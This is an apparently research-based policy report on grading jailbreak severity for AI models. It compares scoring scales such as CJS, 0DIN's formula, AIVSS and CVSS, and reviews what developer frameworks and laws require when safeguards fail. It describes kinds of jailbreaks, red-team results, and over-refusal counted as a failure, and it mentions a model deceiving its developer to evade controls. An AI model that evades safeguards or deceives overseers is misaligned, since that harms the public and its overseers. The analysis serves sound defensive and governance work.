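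Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2023, 12% with today's open-weight models, 18% with a rival's poorly guarded hosted model, and 20% with the newly jailbroken one. The same jailbreak then has three different measures of uplift:

| Purpose of the comparison | Baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to restrict this model alone | 18% | 2 points |
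| Deciding whether to act on both hosted models | 12% | 8 points |
| Tracking how much AI has helped attackers in total | 2% | 18 points |

On these numbers, withdrawing only the jailbroken model would achieve little, but making both companies fix their safeguards would achieve four times as much. The 10 points that open-weight models have added would remain, and only better defences for the targets could reduce them.

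If a regulator used only the 2023 baseline, almost any jailbreak would look serious because current models help so much with ordinary permitted work. The grade would no longer separate urgent findings from minor ones. It makes more sense to grade a jailbreak against what the regulator cannot change, and to publish the total uplift since 2023 alongside the grade so that a slow rise stays visible.

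Open-weight releases need stricter treatment because they permanently raise the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each new release by how much risk it adds over the last one. A regulator can avoid this by judging new weights against the fixed 2023 baseline and counting the model as an existing tool only once people have downloaded it.

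## Combining the measures into one grade

A jailbreak may score high on one measure, such as reliability, breadth or uplift, and low on another. A severity grade combines the measures into one rating, so that people can compare jailbreaks and decide which to deal with first. Whoever designs the scale has to decide how much a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. Depending on that decision, a powerful jailbreak that only its discoverer knows could rank above or below a weak one that is widely known.

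### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the multiple were four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

The grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is Anthropic's term for uplift. It runs from 0 to 4.
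- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already has the technique needs to produce a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

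Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve skill, but capability gain is about skill in hacking and ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak could greatly help expert hackers and still take weeks of careful prompting to use.

The grader then works through these steps:

1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and record the finding as CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
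3. Convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Decide whether to raise that level. The grader may not lower it.

Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include that a jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, that it is dangerous in combination with other open findings, and that nobody can fix it soon because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale, but not the totals that separate one level from the next. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates help with SQL injection, a standard attack on website databases, as CJS-0 when the example comes from common tutorials.

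The cut-offs matter because a single point can change the level. The makers of the Drupal website software use an older additive scale for flaws in their code, described in their *Security risk levels defined*. They score each flaw on six metrics, add the scores to get a total between 0 and 25, and divide the totals into five bands. A flaw with 14 points is "moderately critical" and one with 15 is "critical", although two careful scorers could easily differ by a point.

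### 0DIN's formula

0DIN is a bug bounty programme for AI systems that pays researchers according to severity and impact, as described in 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores each technique from 0 to 10:

*score = 2.5 BV + 1.5 BM + 3 RT + 3 FD*

| Variable | Meaning | How 0DIN calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| BV | Spread across vendors | Vendors affected ÷ vendors tested (at most 6) |
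| BM | Spread across models | Models affected ÷ models tested (at most 15) |
| RT | Retargetability | Subjects on which it works ÷ subjects tested, or 0 if nobody can adapt it to other subjects |
| FD | Fidelity | Average quality of the answers, from 0% to 100% |

In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. These results contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points respectively, for a total score of 6.95.

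0DIN has five standard tests. Four check whether the model gives instructions for making drugs or weapons, and the fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel the model reproduces word for word. To qualify for a bounty, an answer must contain at least 70% of the expected content, or 80% on the Harry Potter test. A technique that works only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere does not qualify, because 0DIN considers those models too prone to breaking their own rules.

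These fixed tests make the score easy to repeat, and outsiders can calculate it without a developer's private data. However, 0DIN does not measure uplift, so a perfect copy of information found in every library would get full marks for fidelity. The formula also has no term for discoverability. Transfer to other vendors and models makes up 40% of the score, but it has no axis in CJS.

### Grading three invented findings

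These three invented findings show how the scales differ:

- **The public trick** is a sentence on a popular forum. It works at once on 12 of 15 models, from all six vendors, and on four of five hacking subjects. The answers are good but barely improve on free online guides.
- **The secret universal jailbreak** took a trusted researcher months to find. It works on only one model, but there it gives expert-level help with all five subjects.
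- **The narrow jailbreak** also works on only one model and takes many attempts. It yields a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and nothing else.

0DIN's standard tests do not cover hacking, so the example applies 0DIN's formula to five hacking subjects instead. It also assumes that every CJS axis runs from 0 to 4, as the capability gain axis does.

| Measure | Public trick | Secret universal jailbreak | Narrow jailbreak |
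|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **CJS total out of 16** | **CJS-0 at once, or 13** | **11** | **5, before any increase** |
| Vendors affected | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Models affected | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Retargetability | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% | 100% |
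| **0DIN score out of 10** | **8.8** | **6.2** | **3.5** |

The scales differ most on the public trick, which 0DIN ranks first. Under CJS, its rank depends entirely on the grader's least certain judgement, which is whether to score "barely better than a free guide" as 0 or 1. With a 0, the trick is graded informational. With a 1, it ranks above a jailbreak that gives experts serious help with everything.

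Either score can also stay the same after news that should make developers more worried. If someone leaked the secret universal jailbreak, its CJS total would rise from 11 to 15, but its 0DIN score would stay at 6.2. If testers instead found that it worked on every model from every vendor, its 0DIN score would rise to 9.7, but its CJS total would not change.

The narrow jailbreak comes last under 0DIN, and also under CJS unless the grader gives the public trick a zero for capability gain. Yet its one output might let an attacker into thousands of companies. Under CJS, the grader can raise the level for this reason, but 0DIN's formula has no such step. Grading the flaw separately from the technique that found it would also make sense. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the update, that output is harmless even if the jailbreak still works.

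### Adding or multiplying the scores

When a scale adds the scores from its axes, a point on any axis counts equally toward the total. The public trick scores 1 on capability gain, three points less than the secret universal jailbreak. But it scores four points more on discoverability and one more on ease of weaponization, so its total is higher, 13 to 11.

There is a mathematical argument for adding. Expected harm comes from multiplying several factors, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

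*log(a × b) = log a + log b*

If each point on every axis stood for a tripling of harm, adding the points would amount to multiplying the harms. A total of 13 would mean nine times (3²) as much harm as a total of 11. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". But adding the points works this way only if a point means the same multiple on every axis, and the draft gives no measurements to support that.

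Capability gain also needs a stopping rule because of the logarithm. A jailbreak with no uplift does no extra harm however many people have it, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no score on the other axes can offset. A technique that scores zero for breadth or discoverability can still do harm, because those zeros mean only that it works on one vulnerability or is hard to get.

This is why multiplying the raw scores would be a mistake. Zeros would wipe out both the secret universal jailbreak and the narrow one, leaving the public trick as the only finding with a positive score. A better alternative is to multiply capability gain by the sum of the other three axes:

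| Rule | Public trick, gain 0 | Public trick, gain 1 | Secret universal jailbreak | Narrow jailbreak | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four, with the stopping rule | 0 | 13 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Multiply all four | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Gain × (breadth + ease + discoverability) | 0 | 12 | 28 | 4 | 48 |

The mixed rule ranks the secret universal jailbreak first. It also needs no separate stopping rule, because a zero on capability gain makes the whole score zero. Raising the public trick's capability gain from 0 to 1 moves its score from zero to a quarter of the maximum, instead of to four fifths. The narrow jailbreak scores only 4 out of 48, so graders would still need the power to raise a grade.

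The mixed rule may be wrong about the public trick, because a tiny uplift for a million people could do more total harm than a large uplift for one researcher who never misuses it. The ranking makes sense if the secret is likely to leak, or if one skilled attacker can do far more damage than many unskilled ones. Before anyone uses a rule to restrict a model, designers should test it on past findings that experts have already ranked.

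### The Frontier Model Forum, OWASP and Scale AI

According to Ferreira, the rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 follows the way software flaws are scored. The measures he lists (capability gain, scope and ease of deployment) correspond closely to three of the four CJS axes. If a scale left out the fourth axis, discoverability, a leak would not change a jailbreak's grade, and developers would have to decide separately how quickly to act. In the invented example, the secret universal jailbreak would then score 11 points and the public trick 9, even if the trick got a 1 for capability gain.

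The Forum is "an industry-supported non-profit" (Meserole, 2026). Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also helped Anthropic start work on CJS. This overlap makes a single industry scale more likely, but member companies may not endorse every detail of the proposal.

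OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber. It produces a numerical score, accounts for how easily someone could exploit the weakness, and comes with an online calculator. It focuses initially on AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

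That focus takes into account what the jailbroken model can reach, which CJS and 0DIN leave out. A technique that is a nuisance on a customer service chatbot is an emergency on an agent that can change a company's live systems. The model's developer often does not know how the model is being used, so the company using it would have to adjust the grade. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies will not, because few adjusted the grades given to software flaws.

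Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler scheme. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) score the user's request and the model's answer separately, then use both scores to judge how serious a finding is. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Separate scores help with the narrow jailbreak, where an ordinary-looking request might produce a very dangerous answer.

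Their results also show why capability gain is hard to score. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model gave one less than 16% of the time. Attackers can therefore get some answer to many of these requests without a jailbreak, but the grader still has to check whether those answers are as good as the jailbroken model's.

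### CVSS and its record

These scales take their basic idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades. To score a flaw, an analyst records how an attacker can reach it, how difficult the attack is and what access it requires. The analyst also records how much the attack could damage the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data and systems. CVSS converts these answers into a number from 0 to 10.

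CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common scale for rating vulnerabilities. Before it, they had to convert between incompatible ratings. Resilient Cyber warns that the same will happen with jailbreaks if every AI developer and regulator invents its own scale.

CVSS version 4, the latest, also avoids adding unlike things. It first sorts combinations of answers into ranked groups, then bases the score on the combination of groups. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows one of these sorts, which divides the effects on other connected systems into three levels and puts any threat to people's physical safety in the highest. Designers of a jailbreak scale could similarly ask experts to rank whole profiles, such as "expert-level help, broad, secret", without first deciding how many points secrecy is worth.

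CVSS has been a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that prioritizing flaws by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to choosing them at random. The US government used CVSS scores for years to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that policy with a method based on decision trees.

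The basic CVSS score describes how bad an attack would be, but attackers also choose flaws for other reasons. They may already have a working tool for one flaw, or many of their targets may run the affected program. The score also does not fall as defenses improve, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10. Capability gain in CJS does change as other tools improve, which makes CJS better suited to deciding what is urgent today.

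This record is stronger evidence against how people used CVSS than against CVSS itself, because a description of severity can be accurate without predicting what attackers will do. The mistake was to base deadlines on that description, and governments could repeat it by basing automatic restrictions on a CJS level.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features and data from organisations that watch for attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, companies that use EPSS can reduce their risk as much as they would with CVSS while doing one eighth of the repair work.

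Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will exploit 50, and it repairs the 400 with the highest CVSS scores. If CVSS is no better than chance at predicting exploitation, those 400 will include about 20 of the 50. With EPSS, the company could prevent the same 20 attacks by repairing only 50 flaws.

Probability alone is not enough either, because it leaves out the damage. Suppose the public trick has a 90% chance of use in an attack this month and would do $10,000 of extra harm, while the secret universal jailbreak has a 2% chance but would do $5 million. The expected harm is $9,000 for the public trick and $100,000 for the secret jailbreak, so a developer that looked only at the probabilities would fix the wrong one first. EPSS has the same limitation, since its scores do not include how important the affected system is to its owner.

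CJS uses ease of weaponization and discoverability as indicators of the probability that a jailbreak will be used. These are reasonable, but they depend on a grader's judgement, whereas EPSS is trained on records of actual attacks. A similar system for jailbreaks would need data on which techniques people used, on which models and how often. Most of that data is in developers' private logs.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member developers have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another. If they also shared how often each technique appeared in their traffic, they could check whether the jailbreaks they graded as easy and discoverable were the ones people used. Without that check, a jailbreak scale could predict use as poorly as CVSS predicts exploitation for years before anyone noticed.

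### Developers grading their own models

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low grade, since a high one could lead to bad publicity, lost sales or a government order. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what outside researchers face when they report a jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has better access than most because it tests unreleased models for many developers, but the developers still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

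CJS offers some protection by forbidding anyone to lower the level that the four scores produce, but it does not protect the scores themselves. In the invented example, a developer could move the public trick from 13 points to informational by changing one score from 1 to 0. It could do this in good faith, since reasonable people would disagree about which score is right. Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks that researchers report to it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, so it is usually the first to judge a Fable 5 jailbreak.

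There are good reasons to let developers give the first grade anyway. They can run the unguarded model for comparison and search their logs for earlier uses of the technique. They can also start within hours, without sending a dangerous technique to more people.

An outside grader would not have the developer's conflict of interest but could have others. A bounty hunter who is paid by severity benefits from a high grade, and a competitor may too. Officials who have already restricted a model have a reason to defend a high grade.

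Publishing the individual scores would make self-grading easier to check. Every Drupal security advisory includes a short code showing how Drupal scored each metric, so readers can recalculate the total or dispute one part of it. A developer could do the same for a jailbreak without revealing the technique. An outside laboratory can test a claim like "Capability gain 0, compared with these eight models" much more easily than a grade of "minor".

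### Who should keep the scale

One organisation can maintain a scale while others use it to grade findings. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains CVSS, while software makers and public databases do most of the scoring. Resilient Cyber proposes that a similar body maintain a jailbreak scale. It names OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI as candidates, with OWASP's AIVSS as the most natural choice. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of AIVSS, so he is not a neutral judge of it. AIVSS's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it is not wholly independent of the developers. But they also include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, MIT and the bank JP Morgan, which should make it hard for any single group to control.

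The Frontier Model Forum has an advantage because its members already exchange jailbreaks in confidence, but it is funded by the companies whose models it would rate. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a separate standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies want to model it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies planned to set up their body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would therefore lack the part of the FINRA model that best answers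 the charge that the companies are grading themselves.

A government could also set the scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI models within six months, test the levels against real incidents and specify the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be based on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and independent examiners would check developers from inside the companies. The levels would apply to models, not jailbreaks, but the two ratings would work well together because a jailbreak is more dangerous on a more dangerous model. However, a government that can order a model offline is a party to any dispute about how severe a jailbreak is, as the Commerce Department was in June.

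An independent testing organisation may be best placed to settle disputed grades. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that FAR.AI can compare four companies' safeguards under identical conditions, and FAR.AI published the results even though some were embarrassing. But FAR.AI also does testing work for developers, which makes it somewhat dependent on them. Requiring two such organisations to grade a disputed finding separately would reduce that risk and show how much their judgements vary.

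In a workable arrangement, a body with members from inside and outside the industry would be in charge of the scale, the developer would assign the first grade, and either the developer or a government could ask for an independent second grade within a few days. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have asked for a second opinion on capability gain, by far the most important axis in their dispute. Anthropic had already named the models it considered equivalent, so an outside laboratory could have started by repeating those comparisons.

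## What safety frameworks and laws require when safeguards fail

After grading a jailbreak, a developer has to check what its own published policies and the law require before choosing a response. As of December 2026, they require little, because most of the duties depend on what a model can do or on harm that has already happened. A jailbreak found after launch does not change what the model can do, and often nobody has used it to cause harm yet.

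### What the companies have promised

Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and reported that twelve companies had one by December 2025. The table below covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025).

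| Company | Safeguards required | If a jailbreak appears after launch | Restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons: measures "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" (a recommendation to the whole industry) | No specific trigger; a risk report every three to six months | No duty, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
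| OpenAI | For models at the High capability level: "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment | On reasonable evidence of failure, OpenAI will "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | No duty to withdraw; an internal advisory group recommends and company leaders decide |
| Google DeepMind | For models at a Critical Capability Level: an approved safety case, meaning a written argument that the safeguards are adequate, before general release | Updates the safety case and safeguards if monitoring shows a need | Conditions for halting deployment plans |

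METR's comparison also covers the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) as they stood in December 2025:

| Company | Operative words | Sets times for evaluations | Conditions for halting deployment plans | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | If a model reaches the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
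| Microsoft | Four risk levels, "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Past a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | No | Yes | No |

METR uses the term "conditions for halting deployment" for commitments to stop deploying a model when dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. That describes a decision before launch, so it may not cover a serious jailbreak found later. A company could argue that the commitment also applies when safeguards fail in use, or that it met the commitment by having safeguards ready at launch.

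### Anthropic's policy and its missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds, which cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. None covers hacking. The version in force in June 2026, which was two weeks old when Amazon's report reached the White House, contained no threshold that the jailbreak of Fable 5 could have affected.

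For weapons, the recommended safeguards are stronger when the attackers are more capable. At the lowest threshold, safeguards should stop individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, even well-funded, well-staffed groups should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Once AI can automate research, the same should be true of teams backed by the most capable states.

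These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own, more modest plan for the lowest threshold is to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with bug bounties, access controls and other protections. Those initial classifiers let some jailbreaks through, so Anthropic could follow this plan while a particular jailbreak still worked.

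The reporting schedule is also too slow for jailbreaks. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered its models up to 15 July. If someone had found a jailbreak on 16 July, the company could have waited until the next report, due by mid-February 2027, to include it. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when the safeguards on an existing model turn out to be weaker than it thought.

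Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were stricter about deployment. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The company dropped this requirement in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay models only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

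In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it would respond to a new jailbreak by first trying to patch it. If it could not do so at once, it would change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules, and it would send difficult cases to human reviewers. The plan did not include withdrawing the model.

### OpenAI's duty to review

OpenAI's framework comes closer to requiring action after a jailbreak. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will verify the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A reproducible jailbreak of a model at the High level would presumably count as such evidence. However, the framework sets no deadline for the review and no minimum response.

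The review could also end with no change. OpenAI can justify a deployment by arguing that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misuse before it does too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. A jailbreak undermines only the first argument. If monitoring would still stop an attacker in time, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the safeguards as a whole remain sufficient.

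When the advisory group recommends a change, it tries to keep the change "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This favours a patch over a withdrawal when a patch is enough. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a jailbreak could cause great damage and still fall below the level the framework addresses.

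In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" these risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, objects that OpenAI never specifies how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. The objection is correct about jailbreaks in particular, because a company that has not stated in advance how often its safeguards may fail has a lot of freedom to decide that they are still good enough.

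The framework has a stricter rule for models at Critical, its highest level, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and released it with stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, which suggests that OpenAI took the higher level seriously, but it had written the rule so that it could end the halt itself.

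### Which promises the law enforces

California law can make a developer's voluntary safety promises enforceable. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

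Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and the response to safety incidents, and keeps the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. OpenAI complies through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, although OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. The compliance frameworks, though less well known, are therefore the best place to start when finding out what each company must do about a jailbreak.

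OpenAI's legal document is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework* in some ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the framework's. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. It could list a universal jailbreak as one of these conditions, so that a clear trigger is in place before anyone finds one.

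For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting its risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that must comply with the EU and Californian rules, would similarly require a developer to repeat its full risk assessment whenever the assumptions behind its decision changed materially. If a developer had accepted a model's risk because testers had found no universal jailbreak in biology, finding one would require a new assessment even if nobody had been harmed, but finding a narrow jailbreak probably would not.

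### Whether a jailbreak counts as an incident

The rules on reporting incidents mostly require harm:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Does a jailbreak without proven harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
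| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, with a narrow exception for deception by the model itself |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably not |

California law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, an injury or death caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, or an injury or death caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth applies even if no one is harmed, and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In a jailbreak, a person tricks the model, so developers do not have to report jailbreaks on the fourth ground.

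The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered critical failures of technical controls if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have met that test. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's.

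There are good reasons to require reports only when a jailbreak causes harm. Bug bounties and public competitions produce so many jailbreaks that a duty to report all of them would overwhelm officials with minor findings. But if officials hear of jailbreaks only after harm occurs, they learn of the worst ones too late to prevent it. A duty to report universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains would produce far fewer reports and still give officials some warning.

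### What governments can do without an incident

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without waiting for an incident. It can evaluate a model and request that the company change, restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

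Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, but the Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks. If a signatory finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, it must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The company makes this finding first, but the Commission can challenge it. Of the texts discussed here, the Code most clearly connects a failed safeguard to withdrawing a model.

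In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, ten days before Fable 5 went offline. But the Commerce Department relied on export law for its order against the model. Anthropic has since proposed a federal law on catastrophic AI risks. It wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless the federal rules are at least as strong as those it proposed.

The government institutes that know the most about jailbreaks have little power over deployment. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot delay a release or order a withdrawal. Even after its testers had jailbroken GPT-5.6, OpenAI and, in practice, the US government decided whether to release the model. The institute can influence developers by showing them the weaknesses and publishing its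 findings.

CAISI, its American counterpart, also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot itself take a model offline. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which can use export controls. In June the department was not required to wait for CAISI's assessment of Fable 5's safeguards or to follow it.

Based on the public facts, none of the incident rules required a report on the Fable 5 jailbreak, because nobody had shown any harm. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, and Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold. The most direct duty to act on a jailbreak alone came afterwards, when Anthropic promised the US government that it would investigate and report any significant jailbreak it identified. The promise came with no public definition of "significant."

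### How precisely the texts describe a jailbreak

None of these texts contains a severity scale for jailbreaks. The EU Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and California's law similarly requires thresholds for a model's capabilities. A narrow jailbreak and a universal jailbreak of the same model therefore fall under the same tier.

Some of the wording corresponds to the measures testers use. Anthropic's "reliably" refers to reproducibility. "Sustainably" suggests that a jailbreak matters more if it keeps working after the developer responds. The references to small teams and well-resourced attackers are about skill and cost. The current thresholds omit breadth, although Anthropic recognised its importance in a note on its May 2025 revision, explaining that many people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak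 than by stealing the weights.

Without numbers, these words do not settle hard cases. Under Anthropic's wording, a developer could call safeguards "difficult" to circumvent if an expert needs seven hours to do it, as in the UK institute's test. A regulator could reply, under the same wording, that the technique is easy to reuse once someone has found it.

The frameworks also use older baselines than a jailbreak grader might. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices making known biological or chemical weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what other current models offer could still add a great deal by these older baselines. A developer that compares only with current models could therefore grade it as harmless even though it defeats safeguards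 the developer's own framework requires.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to approve a risk report if comparisons with other developers play a major role in a decision to go ahead. No similar check applies when a developer uses such a comparison to give a jailbreak a low grade.

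### Whether to write grades into rules

The best argument for putting severity grades into rules is that companies now write, interpret and revise their own standards. Anthropic loosened its conditions for deployment in February 2026, and OpenAI started rewriting its framework as Astra approached the highest threshold. Both may have had good reasons, but outsiders could not hold either company to the earlier version. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, writing that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

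Grades would also restrain governments. If the law had set a minimum severity for emergency orders, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why it thought the Fable 5 jailbreak met it. Anthropic could have contested a specific score instead of a general claim about national security.

The case for leaving grades to judgement is that rigid rules can quickly become outdated. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid. It had also committed to evaluating its models every three months, but finished one round three days late because its staff wanted better results. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A fixed deadline for grading a jailbreak could also lead to rushed work, because graders would have much less time.

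Attaching a severe penalty to a grade could also lead developers to grade less honestly. If CJS-3 meant automatic withdrawal, a developer would have a strong reason to score a jailbreak one point lower on some axis. A competitor could hire people to search for a jailbreak just severe enough to take a rival's model offline. The US government's experience with repair deadlines based on CVSS scores is another reason for caution.

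These objections are much stronger against rules that dictate the response to a jailbreak than against rules that dictate how to assess and report it. A law could require a developer to reproduce any credible report of a universal jailbreak within two days, notify the regulator if it works, and get an independent grade within a week. A false alarm would then take some staff time, but it would not cut off every user as a mistaken withdrawal would. California's incident rules already work this way, since they set deadlines for reports but do not prescribe what the developer must do about the model.

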